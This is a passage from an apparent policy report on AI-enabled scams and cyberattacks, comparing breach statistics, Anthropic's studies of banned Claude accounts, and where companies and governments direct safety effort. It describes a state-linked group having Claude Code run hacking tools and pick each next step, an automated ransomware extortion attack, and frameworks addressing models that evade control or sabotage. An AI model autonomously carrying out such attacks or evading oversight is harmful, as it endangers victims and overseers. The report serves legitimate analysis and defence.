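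The plausible email loses heavily when people have to answer the replies, but it earns three times as much as the absurd one when a model answers them. Herley notes that when an attempt costs nothing, the attacker has little reason for restraint. Scam messages will therefore probably become more believable, and cautious people, who used to recognise the absurd stories and ignore them, will probably reply more often.

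Criminal organisations have a strong motive to automate this work. According to *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, about 87 percent of the workforce in romance-baiting scams handles the repetitive, scripted chats that come before the theft. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI, from late 2024 into 2025, mentioned using it daily, though that includes translation and fake pictures as well as chat.

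Scammers probably won't stop filtering altogether, because some later steps will still be expensive. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models a scammer who commits more effort only as he becomes convinced that the other person is a real victim and not a decoy. Herley suggested using decoys because they make real victims rarer among those who reply, and a criminal who depends on rare victims is very sensitive to that. But if the scammer's side of the conversation costs 2 cents, a decoy that wastes his time does him little damage unless it also gets him to reveal something like a mule's bank account, which he could then lose. Scammers may therefore move their filtering from the first email to just before they reveal something they can't easily replace.

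### Arrests and protection

Criminals' profits are only a small part of what cybercrime costs. Anderson, Barton and colleagues set out to count the rest in *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime* (2012). Britain's Ministry of Defence had asked for the study after a report for the government put the national cost at £27 billion a year, which many people did not believe.

Anderson and colleagues separate four amounts. In phishing, *criminal revenue* is the money that thieves take from people's accounts. *Direct losses* are what victims suffer, including the time they spend resetting their accounts. *Indirect losses* fall on society whether or not a particular attack succeeds, for example when people avoid online banking and banks have to keep more branches open. *Defence costs* include spam filters, antivirus software and police work. The cost to society is the sum of the last three. It leaves out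 criminal revenue because including it would largely count the victims' losses twice.

Defenders can spend far more than attackers earn. The network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners about $2.7 million, while the world probably spent over $1 billion on preventing spam. Anderson and colleagues put worldwide spending on antivirus software at $3.4 billion a year and on policing cybercrime at $400 million. The policing figure is rough, because they took $100 million of US federal spending, assumed that the states spent as much again, and doubled the result because the United States seemed to do about half the work. They chose not to publish a total because the errors in the largest items are bigger than some of the other items.

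They concluded that society should perhaps spend less on protection such as antivirus software and firewalls, but certainly "an awful lot more" on catching and punishing criminals. A few gangs are behind many of the incidents, so a few arrests could prevent many crimes. But police have little incentive to make those arrests when the victims and criminals live in different countries.

The follow-up, *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), reached broadly the same conclusion. By then about half of all property crime was online. Tax and welfare fraud cost a typical citizen a few hundred dollars a year, payment fraud tens of dollars, and new kinds of computer crime only tens of cents. Defending against the systems behind payment fraud and the new crimes cost tens of dollars. The paper singled out the failure to prosecute people who run services for other criminals. Clayton, who co-wrote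 it, observed in his talk *Plus Ça Change* (2019) that criminals still did not expect to be caught and usually were not.

The case for arrests is good, but the comparison of losses with defence costs doesn't prove it. Spam may have earned so little because the filters worked. Whether a billion dollars of filtering is too much depends on how much spam and fraud would get through if the world spent $900 million instead. Anderson and colleagues rightly say that a government should keep spending as long as each extra dollar prevents at least a dollar of loss, but their figures are totals, which don't show how much loss the last dollar prevented. They also didn't measure how many crimes an extra arrest prevents, or how soon another gang takes over the business.

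The figures are also old. In 2025, Americans reported losing about $25 per person to investment fraud, far more than the tens of cents per person for new computer crimes in 2019, although much of the $25 should probably be counted as older kinds of fraud. If losses have grown faster than spending on protection, the case for cutting that spending is weaker now.

Herley's model provides another argument for arrests, because he assumes that online criminals run almost no risk of being caught and that their costs hold them back. AI is now cutting those costs. A real chance of prison would be a deterrent that cheaper AI does not weaken, and when a gang attacks a million people, any of them could report it to the police.

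### Attackers who do not need a profit

This reasoning predicts little about governments or people with a cause. Herley limits his analysis to financially motivated attackers and notes that many others aim only to get in. A spy agency does not have to sell the documents it steals for more than the break-in cost. Carlini and colleagues also exclude states, but because states already had ample resources, so the language models of 2025 were unlikely to help them much. The computer worm NotPetya, which the 2019 study attributes to state actors, cost some companies large sums, a side effect that no calculation of its makers' profit would have predicted.

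Costs still matter to such attackers, because their budgets and staff are limited. An agency that can break into thirty organisations with the effort that three used to take will probably attack more. But the model has no break-even point for an agency, so it cannot identify targets that are safe because attacking them isn't worth the money.

Some ordinary harm falls outside the model as well. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* also found clear signs of automated harassment of women, including a forum member who boasted of an AI tool that could make "any girl nude". The model covers people who sell such pictures or use them for extortion, but not people who only want to humiliate a classmate and don't care whether the victim has money.

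## What do cybersecurity records show about common and advanced attacks?

Some large companies publish yearly figures on how often spies and criminals break into computers. In all of them, criminals after money account for far more break-ins than spies do, but the size of the gap depends on which break-ins the company counted.

### Spies and criminals in the Microsoft and Verizon figures

According to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks*, a summary of its 2025 security report, at least 52 percent of attacks with a known motive involved extortion or ransomware, and only 4 percent were purely for espionage. The telecoms company Verizon, which publishes a yearly study of data breaches, found much more spying. Its 2025 edition put espionage behind 17 percent of breaches, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In the 2026 edition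 the figure was 13 percent, with money a motive in 88 percent, as Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports. (The shares can add up to more than 100 percent because an attacker can have two motives.)

Verizon's espionage share is not very stable. It rose 163 percent from one edition to the next, from an implied 6 or 7 percent to 17 percent, and later fell to 13 percent. Verizon attributed the rise mainly to public cases of espionage, and possibly to geopolitical tension. State-linked groups made up 15 percent of external attackers in both the 2025 and 2026 editions, so the fall is little evidence that governments were hacking less.

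Microsoft's *2026 Digital Defense Report* (2026) came out on 1 October, but the ten takeaways Microsoft highlights don't include a new breakdown by motive. This comparison therefore uses Microsoft's 2025 figures, which cover July 2024 to June 2025. Each edition of Verizon's study covers November to October, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), so Microsoft's figures overlap with the 2025 edition by four months and with the 2026 edition by eight. Microsoft's 4 percent is thus better compared with the 2026 edition's 13 percent than with the 2025 edition's 17 percent.

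Some of the remaining gap could come from wording, since Microsoft's 4 percent covers only attacks whose sole purpose was espionage. But wording can't explain much of it. If 88 percent of Verizon's breaches had a financial motive, the other 12 percent did not, and since motives such as ideology are rare, most of that 12 percent was probably espionage alone.

Whose incidents the two companies count probably matters more. Microsoft's motive figures come from its incident response team, according to CircleID's *Microsoft Warns Extortion Drives Majority of Attacks Amid AI Escalation*. Organisations call such a team in an emergency, which ransomware causes immediately and spies try to avoid causing. Verizon combines records from almost a hundred contributors, including police forces, forensic firms and insurers. It also bases its shares on breaches, which it defines as incidents where an unauthorised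 person is confirmed to have obtained data. Successful espionage nearly always meets that definition, but flooding a website with traffic until it crashes usually doesn't.

Microsoft also leaves out attacks whose motive it does not know, and spies are less likely than extortionists to reveal theirs. Suppose investigators handle 100 incidents and identify the motive in 60. If 4 percent of those 60 are espionage, that is two or three cases. If a quarter of the other 40 were also espionage, the share among all 100 would be about 12 percent.

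The 52 percent probably also includes some attacks that were not made for money. It matches the sum of two other Microsoft figures, 33 percent for attacks with an extortion component and 19 percent for "ransomware or destructive activity", and some destructive attacks are sabotage. Microsoft put data theft at another 37 percent. A thief can sell stolen data or pass it to an intelligence service, so the 4 percent figure for espionage is best read as a minimum.

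The mix of victims also affects the totals. The table uses figures from Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026). Its first row overlaps with the others because a small manufacturer counts as both a small business and a manufacturer.

| Victims | Confirmed breaches | Financial motive | Espionage motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small and medium-sized businesses | 7,152 | 100% | None listed |
| Healthcare | 1,438 | 99% | 2% |
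| Manufacturing | 2,713 | 87% | 15% |
| Public administration | 2,410 | 69% | 33% |
| Utilities | 597 | 36% | 71% |

Small and medium-sized businesses account for about a third of the 22,000 breaches, which lowers the overall espionage share. The head of security at a power company should pay much more attention to the 71 percent than to the 13 percent. The espionage share also varies by region, from 3 percent to 36 percent. The region with 3 percent supplied nearly half of the breaches that Verizon could assign to a region. Across the other three regions, espionage was a motive in roughly 28 percent of breaches. Verizon warns that differences in reporting rules and sample sizes affect such comparisons.

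### Many attackers get in the same way

We can't judge how advanced an attack was from the attacker's motive. In the 2026 edition, attackers most often got into organisations through software flaws, which they exploited in 31 percent of breaches, compared with 13 percent for stolen passwords. Many of these flaws are old. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use, and organisations fully fixed only 26 percent of them in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to a complete fix was 43 days.

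Public administration, which attracts both criminals and state-linked groups, had an even higher rate of entry through software flaws, at 40 percent. Both kinds of attacker can exploit an unpatched government server, so patching it defends against ordinary harm and a dramatic threat. A budget that assigns the cost to only one of them will be misleading.

Patching doesn't stop every attack. *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Munera, 2026) reports that attackers used 29 percent of the flaws on the government list in 2025 before anyone had disclosed them publicly. Finding an undisclosed flaw usually takes more skill or money than using a published one.

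States also commit ordinary crimes. In Verizon's 2025 Data Breach Investigations Report, 28 percent of incidents involving state-sponsored groups had a financial motive. Microsoft reports that thousands of North Koreans have taken remote IT jobs abroad and sent their wages home to the government, and that some turned to extortion when their employers discovered them.

### What hackers used Claude for

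Records of computer break-ins seldom show whether the attacker used AI, so for its 2026 report Verizon worked with Anthropic to study what attackers asked Claude to do. Munera, who works in cybersecurity, reports that the study covered 793 actors whom Anthropic took action against for misusing Claude between March 2025 and February 2026. The study rated under 1 percent of them, at most seven, as high or critical risk.

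The researchers matched each person's actions to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. These techniques include hiding malicious code from antivirus software and copying files from a hacked computer. To see how unusual each technique was, the researchers counted the known malicious programs that already used it. The median was 55 programs, according to Verizon's own summary. Under 2.5 percent of 9,897 observations involved a technique found in only one known program or none.

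Verizon concluded that AI was mainly helping attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already knew how to detect. It added that AI's rapid progress might make this assessment obsolete (CGTN, 2026), and noted in its press release that the data predate the latest models (Verizon, 2026).

The figures are good evidence that most of these people were not inventing new kinds of attack, but weaker evidence that they were harmless, because a well-known technique can still do great damage. Encrypting a victim's files is an old technique, yet ransomware was involved in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data. The method also makes new techniques hard to find, because researchers who sort behaviour into a catalogue of known techniques will mostly find known ones. The catalogue had no entry for an AI that runs several stages of an attack by itself.

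### Why Anthropic's own analysis was more alarming

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) extended the study by a month, to 832 accounts, and found that the share at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second.

This is compatible with Verizon's figure of under 1 percent, because Verizon counted only high and critical risk. The longer study added 39 accounts. If all of them were high or critical and the earlier ratings stayed the same, the high and critical total would be at most 46 of 832, or under 6 percent. Most of the increase must therefore have been from low risk to medium.

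The risk score runs from 0 to 100 and adds up how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any one of them makes the whole score zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that someone who builds working malware but has no known victim still gets a score. That is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate, but the score doesn't measure how much damage anyone did, and a medium-risk account may have harmed nobody.

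The jump from 33 to 56 percent also looks large compared with the changes in what people did. The median number of techniques per account was 16 in both halves, and the most common techniques changed little. Use of Claude to find accounts inside a hacked network rose 8.9 percent, and its use to automate copying data out of one rose 6.2 percent. Its use for phishing fell 8.6 percent, and its use for building tools fell 12 percent. These changes do suggest that people were using Claude more for the later stages of their attacks. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the higher scores.

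They also state that the number of people using AI for hacking is growing. That may be true, but these data can't show it, because Anthropic banned more accounts than the 832 in the sample and chose these because it had enough detail about their techniques. If the selection method stayed the same, such a sample can show how the mix of behaviour changed, but not how many attackers there were.

### Skill was a poor guide to risk

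Guru and colleagues also tested whether more skilled attackers were riskier. Skill was part of the risk score, so they removed it from the score before comparing the two. The correlation was only 0.28, so differences in skill account for about 8 percent of the variation in the remaining score. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

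Anthropic explains this by saying that Claude can now do technical work for people who couldn't do it themselves. This is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it. Anthropic didn't compare these people with attackers from before they had AI, and it had banned all 832 of them for what they did. Such selection tends to weaken a correlation. A university that admits people for either grades or sporting talent will find little connection between grades and success among its students, even if grades matter a lot among applicants. The data would also leave out highly skilled attackers who wrote their own tools or hid their purpose.

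How people used Claude was a better guide to which accounts were riskiest. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used it for "lateral movement", getting from one computer to others inside a hacked network. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 across all accounts. Developing malware was too common to distinguish the riskiest accounts from the rest, since 560 accounts used Claude for it.

GTG-1002, Anthropic's label for the state-linked group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, received the highest possible score, 100. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, and several low-risk accounts used more. Its hacking tools were open-source programs that security testers use. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because it connected these tools to Claude Code and had the model run them and choose each next step. But the group also broke into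 government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Because the score includes the attacker's profile and the impact, the group would probably have ranked near the top even if people had typed every command.

An advanced attacker got far using common tools, which matters for how safety effort is divided. Criminals can copy a program that connects a model to public tools more easily than they can copy secret techniques. According to Microsoft (2026), criminals carried out the first documented automated ransomware extortion attack in July 2026, less than a year after Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign. Microsoft found that such AI-run attacks were still few and that people still directed most complex break-ins.

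### People missing from the banned accounts

Both Claude studies leave out most of the ordinary harm discussed in this report. Anthropic selected the accounts for breaking its rules on hacking, so someone who used Claude only to chat with romance-scam victims had little chance of being included. The finding that under 1 percent were high or critical risk therefore applies to hackers and can't be used to compare them with scammers.

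The studies also can't include people Anthropic never caught. Careful users are harder to catch, and a spy agency has good reason to be careful. If GTG-1002 had spread its innocent-looking tasks over many accounts, each account might have looked harmless. Nor can the studies include people who use another company's model or run an open one on their own computers. The number of these people probably rises as Anthropic's safeguards improve, since refusals give attackers a reason to switch.

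Nor do the records follow an attack to its end. Anthropic can see that somebody asked for a program to encrypt files, but it often can't see whether the program worked, whether anyone paid, or how much uplift Claude provided. (Published threat reports are also selected by the companies that write them, which makes it harder still to generalise from the cases they describe.)

### A small share of attacks can do most of the harm

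Even a perfect count of attacks would not show which kind does the most harm. If 13 percent of breaches are espionage, they do half the total harm when the average espionage breach is 6.7 times as harmful as the average breach of any other kind. If the share is 4 percent, it has to be 24 times as harmful. Either ratio could be right, since the worst attacks cost thousands of times as much as typical ones.

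The worm NotPetya is the standard example. The American and British governments say Russia's military released it against Ukraine in 2017. It spread around the world, wiping computers at shipping companies, drug makers and many other firms. A White House estimate put the damage at about $10 billion, nearly half of all the losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025. An attack like this would not count toward Verizon's breach shares if it destroyed data without anyone obtaining a copy.

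But criminals can also cause very large losses. Munera puts the damage from the 2025 ransomware attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion), roughly a quarter of the NotPetya estimate. Production stopped for five weeks. Verizon would put this attack in the same category as thousands of small extortions. Victims in its 2026 data paid a median ransom of $139,875, but a median doesn't show how large the biggest losses can be.

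Both totals are rough, and they come from the most expensive cases people could find, so we can't use them to compare the cost of a typical state attack with that of a typical criminal one. Spread over the nine and a half years since 2017, NotPetya cost about $1 billion a year worldwide, or a twentieth of the losses people reported to the FBI in 2025. So far, ordinary crime has probably done more measurable damage than state sabotage, even with NotPetya included. That conclusion depends heavily on there having been only one attack of NotPetya's size, since two more would triple the yearly figure.

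Fraud can add up to similar amounts without any single spectacular loss. In October 2025, American authorities seized about $15 billion in bitcoin from the Prince Group, a Cambodian organisation that they accuse of running scam compounds. That is more than NotPetya is thought to have destroyed, though the seizure's value doesn't measure victims' losses, and bitcoin's price has risen a great deal over the years.

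Financial losses again exclude some of the worst consequences. Microsoft reports that attacks on hospitals and local governments delayed emergency medical care, cancelled school classes and halted transport. Ransomware gangs choose hospitals partly because patients may die if the computers stay down, which pressures the hospital to pay.

The cost of espionage is harder to estimate than that of sabotage or crime. A company whose designs are copied still has the designs, and its computers may keep working normally. The harm comes later, perhaps as a lost contract or a weapon that an enemy knows how to defeat, and by then nobody can say how much of it was due to the theft. Many victims never find out, and governments that do often have reasons to keep quiet. Loss totals rely on records that espionage seldom creates, such as the losses victims report to the FBI or the insurance claims used in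 Verizon's companion study of breach costs. Most totals therefore include little or nothing for espionage, though its true cost could be anything from trivial to enormous.

Some espionage may also be preparation for sabotage. Microsoft describes how three groups linked to the Iranian state attacked shipping and logistics firms in Europe and the Persian Gulf to gain continuing access to commercial data, and it raises the possibility that Iran was preparing to interfere with shipping. The damage may be small if the groups only read the data, but the same break-in could become one of the most expensive on record if they later use their access to stop ships. No one could tell beforehand from a count of past losses which of these would happen.

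## Where do AI companies and governments put their safety effort?

No AI company or government publishes a breakdown of its safety spending by threat. To guess how much goes to biological weapons and how much to scams, outsiders have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the risks that companies name in their policies, the topics of their research papers, the share of police who work on fraud, or the user accounts that companies ban. These sources don't all suggest the same division of effort.

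The few figures that become public are hard to assign to one threat. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 percent to its use of computing power (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but the same kind of monitoring could catch both a criminal who uses a model to break into a bank and a model that misbehaves by itself. Outsiders can't even be sure which teams exist. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

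### The risks that company frameworks cover

Bengio and colleagues summarised the frontier safety frameworks of twelve companies in their February 2026 survey. The table shows how many of the twelve summaries each risk appears in.

| Risk | Companies (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Hacking or malware | 11 |
| AI that speeds up AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control or autonomous operation | 6 |
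| Manipulation or persuasion | 3 |
| Discrimination | 2 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 1 |
| Fraud or scams | 0 |

Cohere, which sells models to businesses, has the only summary that doesn't list biological or chemical weapons and the only one that lists child sexual exploitation. Some summaries only give examples, so a framework may cover more than the count suggests. But Bengio and colleagues also conclude that sexual images made without consent get less emphasis than other risks.

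*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, because they concentrate on fixed categories such as weapons and hacking. Many commitments were too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them, so the frameworks are weak evidence of effort even on the threats they cover.

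OpenAI explains how it chooses its categories, which makes it possible to see why fraud is missing. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), "severe harm" means that thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or that the economy loses hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
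- Tests can measure the capability.
- The harm would be severe in the sense just given.
- The outcome is new, meaning that people could not achieve it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

AI-assisted fraud could meet some of these criteria. Researchers can measure how much models help fraudsters, as the UK AI Security Institute has tried to do, and a scam that costs a hundredth of what it used to might well count as new. Fraud would have much more trouble meeting the severity criterion. Americans reported about $21 billion in losses from all internet crime to the FBI in 2025, roughly a tenth of $200 billion, the lowest figure that "hundreds of billions" could mean. Fraud would probably also fail the last criterion, since losses build up over years, giving banks and police time to respond.

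OpenAI used to include persuasion in its framework, but removed it in April 2025 because it did not fit the criteria. It now handles persuasion through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly says that catastrophic risks are not the only ones the company considers important, and that its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts address others.

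So a company can leave fraud out of its framework and still work on it through its usage policy, but the two policies commit it to different things. Under its framework, OpenAI has promised not to release a model with "High" biological capability until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A usage policy forbids scams and lets the company ban scammers, usually after the model is already on sale. OpenAI's framework would allow the release of a model that was extremely good at romance scams, as long as it stayed below the thresholds for weapons, hacking and self-improvement.

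### Novices and states

The biological thresholds in these policies focus on people who aren't experts, though people sometimes describe the policies as plans to stop foreign governments. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that gives meaningful help to "novice" actors, which it defines as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons is similar, with an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic background. Both companies worry that such a person could do something that used to require an expert.

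The policies do mention states. Anthropic (2026) records that in March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. By February 2026 the equivalent threshold described threat actors more generally, such as expert-backed teams, and Anthropic revised it again in May. Its recommendations for models that can automate research also mention top-tier states. But Anthropic added these provisions to a policy that already covered less skilled people.

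The treatment of hacking also suggests that companies don't rank threats by how sophisticated the attacker is. OpenAI's "High" level partly reflects concern that a model could automate existing cyberattacks and increase their number. That would hit ordinary businesses as well as governments, for the same economic reasons that make cheap scams profitable. OpenAI reserves its "Critical" level for models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI gave a model that rating for the first time.

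Anthropic's February 2026 policy has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems, and one concerns models that automate research. None is specifically about hacking, although Anthropic had announced the Chinese espionage campaign only a few months earlier. That campaign was dramatic and probably the most widely reported misuse of the company's model, but it did not lead to a threshold for espionage. The frameworks follow the severity of the worst outcome more closely than they follow publicity or the attacker's skill.

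### How two laws define the risks

Companies wrote the first frameworks voluntarily, but lawmakers now rely on them. As Stelling and colleagues explain, California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria.

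SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers more than weapons. It sets a threshold of fifty casualties or a billion dollars in damage from a single incident, and the incident must involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading its developer's or user's control; or carrying out a cyberattack or certain crimes with no meaningful human oversight. Those crimes include extortion and theft by false pretences, a form of fraud.

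California's lawmakers included some fraud in the definition, but very little. The definition excludes scams that people direct themselves, even if a chatbot writes the messages, and any single fraud that takes less than a billion dollars. Nearly all the fraud that people report to the FBI falls into at least one of these groups.

To comply with both sets of rules, OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers hacking; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and "harmful manipulation". Manipulation is the closest of these to fraud, and it resembles the persuasion category that OpenAI had removed from its existing framework. The new rules may therefore have widened what the company formally assesses, but not enough to include everyday scams.

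### What researchers publish

A research paper takes months of work, while a company can add a risk to a policy in an afternoon, so papers offer a different kind of evidence about where effort goes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five leading companies and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment (training models to behave as people intend) and on testing models before release.

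Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas where they thought deployed AI posed serious risks, including medicine, finance, misinformation and copyright. About 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers matched. These are shares of all the papers on generative AI, not just the safety papers, which made up only about 16 percent of company papers. Many of the matching papers were not about safety, so the 4 percent can't be compared directly with the 16 percent.

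The group most relevant to ordinary harm is misinformation, which also includes spam and phishing. Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and counted 8 company papers and 53 university papers in this group, about 0.5 percent of the company total and 1.5 percent of the university total. The search had no terms for scams, extortion or fake sexual images, so it could miss a paper on voice-cloning scams, though it would match one on forecasting financial markets. It also had no terms for biological weapons, so the results can't show that companies study weapons instead of scams.

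Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering. Companies use both every day to stop misuse, so the number of papers is a bad guide to how much work companies do in these areas. A company has little reason to publish the details of a scam filter, because scammers would read them. It gains much more from a paper on a new training method, which can attract researchers and impress customers.

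*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a larger study covering all kinds of institutions, used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Safety papers rose from 0.5 percent of the total in 2020 to 6.4 percent in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics. Only 11 percent of safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of ethics papers. Silva argues that attention has shifted from harms that people already suffer to threats such as extinction.

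The growth of safety research is a real finding, but the gap between 11 and 78 percent is partly a result of the definitions. Silva told the models to class a paper as ethics if it was about harm that AI causes to people and groups, such as discrimination, and as safety if it was about securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse or catastrophe. Ethics papers were therefore bound to mention harm to people more often. The comparison also provides little information about fraud, because fraud falls under "misuse", which is in the safety category along with weapons.

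### What developers and researchers list as risks

Rao and colleagues come closer to a direct test by sorting recorded incidents and listed risks into the same categories. Malicious use accounted for 22 percent of incidents, 17 percent of the risks researchers listed, and 4 percent of the risks developers named on their model cards. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15 percent of incidents, and disinformation, surveillance and large influence campaigns another 7 percent. Almost no incidents were classified as involving weapons, hacking or any other malicious use.

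The difference between researchers and incidents is small, and a different choice of news sources might remove it. The difference is much larger for developers, but 44 percent of the risks they named were discrimination and toxic content, and another 37 percent were technical failures. Those are mostly ordinary problems too, and they account for about half of the incidents.

This study also leaves out the developers whose priorities people usually argue about. Many people on Hugging Face publish adapted versions of other people's models. Of the 64,116 cards from July 2024 with a section on risks, about 53,000 still contained the blank template. OpenAI and Anthropic describe the risks of their leading models in their own documents. The 4 percent figure is good evidence that people who share models on Hugging Face rarely write about fraud, but we can infer very little from it about the companies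 with the largest safety budgets.

The incident figures have a different problem because they count each of the 869 incidents from the news once, however much harm it did. One was a deepfake scam that cost Canadian immigrants thousands of dollars. Another was an image search in which the first female "CEO" to appear was a Barbie doll. Counting these equally is reasonable if the aim is to catalogue what can go wrong, but it means that 22 percent is a share of news stories and not of harm.

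### Police and the AI Security Institute

Ordinary harm and public effort are easier to compare in British policing. Fraud made up 43 percent of crime against people over 16 in England and Wales in 2024, with 4.1 million victims, according to the Police Foundation's *A ‘victimless crime’?*. The Home Office's 2023 fraud strategy put fraud's share of police resources at less than 1 percent.

The two percentages exaggerate the mismatch. The 43 percent figure counts a £50 scam and a stabbing as one crime each, though a stabbing needs far more police work. It also leaves out much of what police do, such as looking for missing people and dealing with crimes against businesses. Still, these differences don't easily explain a gap of more than forty to one. The Police Foundation wants ring-fenced money for fraud and a single national body to lead the response, since local forces are badly suited to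 crimes that cross borders.

Most police work outside fraud also deals with ordinary harms, such as burglary, domestic violence and traffic accidents, and police did not move money from fraud to dramatic AI threats. The low spending on fraud therefore shows that a government can neglect one common harm in favour of others. It would be evidence that safety effort favours dramatic threats over ordinary harm only if those threats had received the money instead.

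Britain spends far less on AI safety than on police. The AI Security Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government launched in 2023 with £100 million, mainly to study the most advanced models. Police in England and Wales spend well over £15 billion a year. Half of 1 percent of that is at least £75 million, which may be about as much as the government spends on the institute in a year.

The institute also works on harms short of catastrophe. In 2025 it announced a team on criminal misuse, which works with the Home Office on crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute also ran the study of romance scams and identity theft by Mai and colleagues. Without a budget for each team, outsiders can't tell whether this is a major or minor part of the institute's work.

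### What companies do about everyday misuse

The best evidence against the descriptive claim comes from what companies do after they release their models. Strauss and colleagues cite an Anthropic report from early 2025 that described recruitment fraud, malware and networks of political bots. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations, and a Telegram chatbot that offered help with romance scams. In October 2025, OpenAI reported on scam operations that appeared to be in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. Google's January 2025 report on the misuse of its Gemini models fits the claim better, because it concentrated on government-backed hackers and influence campaigns.

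These case studies show that companies investigate fraud and extortion, but not how much time they spend on it. Companies choose which cases to publish, and a typical report covers both a romance scam and a state-backed hacking group because both are interesting to read about. Strauss and colleagues complain that the misuse Anthropic documented did not lead to a proportionate investment in research on safeguards for deployed models.

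In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, compared with fewer than 1,000 in the same period of 2024. Much of the increase could be due to more users, more uploaded pictures or better detection. Even so, a company that sends this many reports has a substantial system for dealing with an ordinary harm that its *Preparedness Framework* doesn't track.

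Such totals don't measure how effort is divided, and neither does the number of accounts a company bans. Software can close thousands of scammers' accounts in a day, while analysts may spend weeks on one state-linked group. Suppose a company bans 10,000 scammers and one group of spies, spending an average of $1 in staff time on each scammer and $50,000 on the group. Scams account for more than 99.9 percent of its bans but one-sixth of the spending.

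OpenAI also gives ordinary harm a good deal of space in its public statements. Its policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) lists youth safety beside frontier model safety and has a separate item on deepfakes. The company's framework alone would give a different impression of its priorities, although neither document shows what the company spends.

Researchers' stated priorities have also moved towards misuse that is already happening. The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is a list of research priorities with more than 100 contributors from AI companies, government institutes, universities and civil society. It names three priorities as critical after the past year's developments, and the first listed is preventing misuse incidents and making society better able to withstand them. It reports a steep rise in incidents, particularly cyberattacks and sexual abuse material,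 including "nudify" pictures of real people. It also makes societal resilience one of the four main parts of its agenda, because attempts to prevent harm have not been enough.

This is counter-evidence, but little of it concerns fraud. The item on misuse also covers biological and chemical weapons but doesn't mention scams. The consumer protection priorities are mostly about chatbots that reinforce users' harmful beliefs or damage their mental health.

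The consensus also suggests that a shortage of research is not always a sign of neglect. Its contributors consider the science on child safety and image-based abuse comparatively mature. They think the main obstacles are that companies have not adopted common standards and that people can strip safeguards out of models. If they are right, a company that wanted to reduce this harm should spend its next dollar on using existing tools, which would produce no papers and leave its framework unchanged.

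### How far the descriptive claim holds

The claim that safety effort favors dramatic threats is strongest for formal commitments. Companies have tied the release of their models to tests for weapons, hacking and a few other severe dangers, and California and the EU have given those commitments legal force. Nothing comparable exists for scams or fake sexual images. But these dangers are better described as severe than dramatic, since the policies cover novices with pathogens, and Anthropic's has no threshold for the kind of spying that made headlines.

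The evidence on published research supports only the claim that ordinary misuse gets little attention. Most of the other research is on alignment, testing, bias and technical faults. Some alignment research is motivated by fear of catastrophe, but much of it also makes chatbots more useful and more likely to refuse to help scammers, so it can't be counted as effort on dramatic threats alone.

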